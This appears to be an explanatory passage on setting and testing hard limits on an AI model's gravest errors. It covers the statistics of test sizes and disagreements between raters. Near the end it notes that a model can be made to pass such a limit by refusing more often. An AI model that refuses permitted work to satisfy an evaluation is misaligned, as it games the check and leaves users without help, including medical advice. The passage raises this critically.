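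Evaluators who set a hard limit on the gravest errors do not have to decide how many small errors equal a grave one. They could reject any model that labels people as gorillas more than once in 100,000 portraits, however well it identifies dog breeds, and compare the remaining models by their ordinary errors.

How well a limit on grave errors works depends on how evaluators test for it. If the limit is one grave error in 100,000 answers and evaluators require none in 1,000 tests, a model that makes one in every 10,000 answers will pass 90% of the time. If they require none in 300,000 tests, a model that makes one in every 200,000 answers, half the permitted rate, will fail 78% of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors would reject fewer good models but cost more to run.

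A hard limit also treats a model just under it the same as one that almost never makes the error, and it ignores errors that raters place one level below the gravest. The medical studies settle disagreements between raters by opposite rules, so the same model could pass under one rule and fail under the other. A developer can also meet the limit by making the model refuse more often. Refusing to label a photo may do little harm, but for medical advice, evaluators would need a second limit on dangerous omissions.
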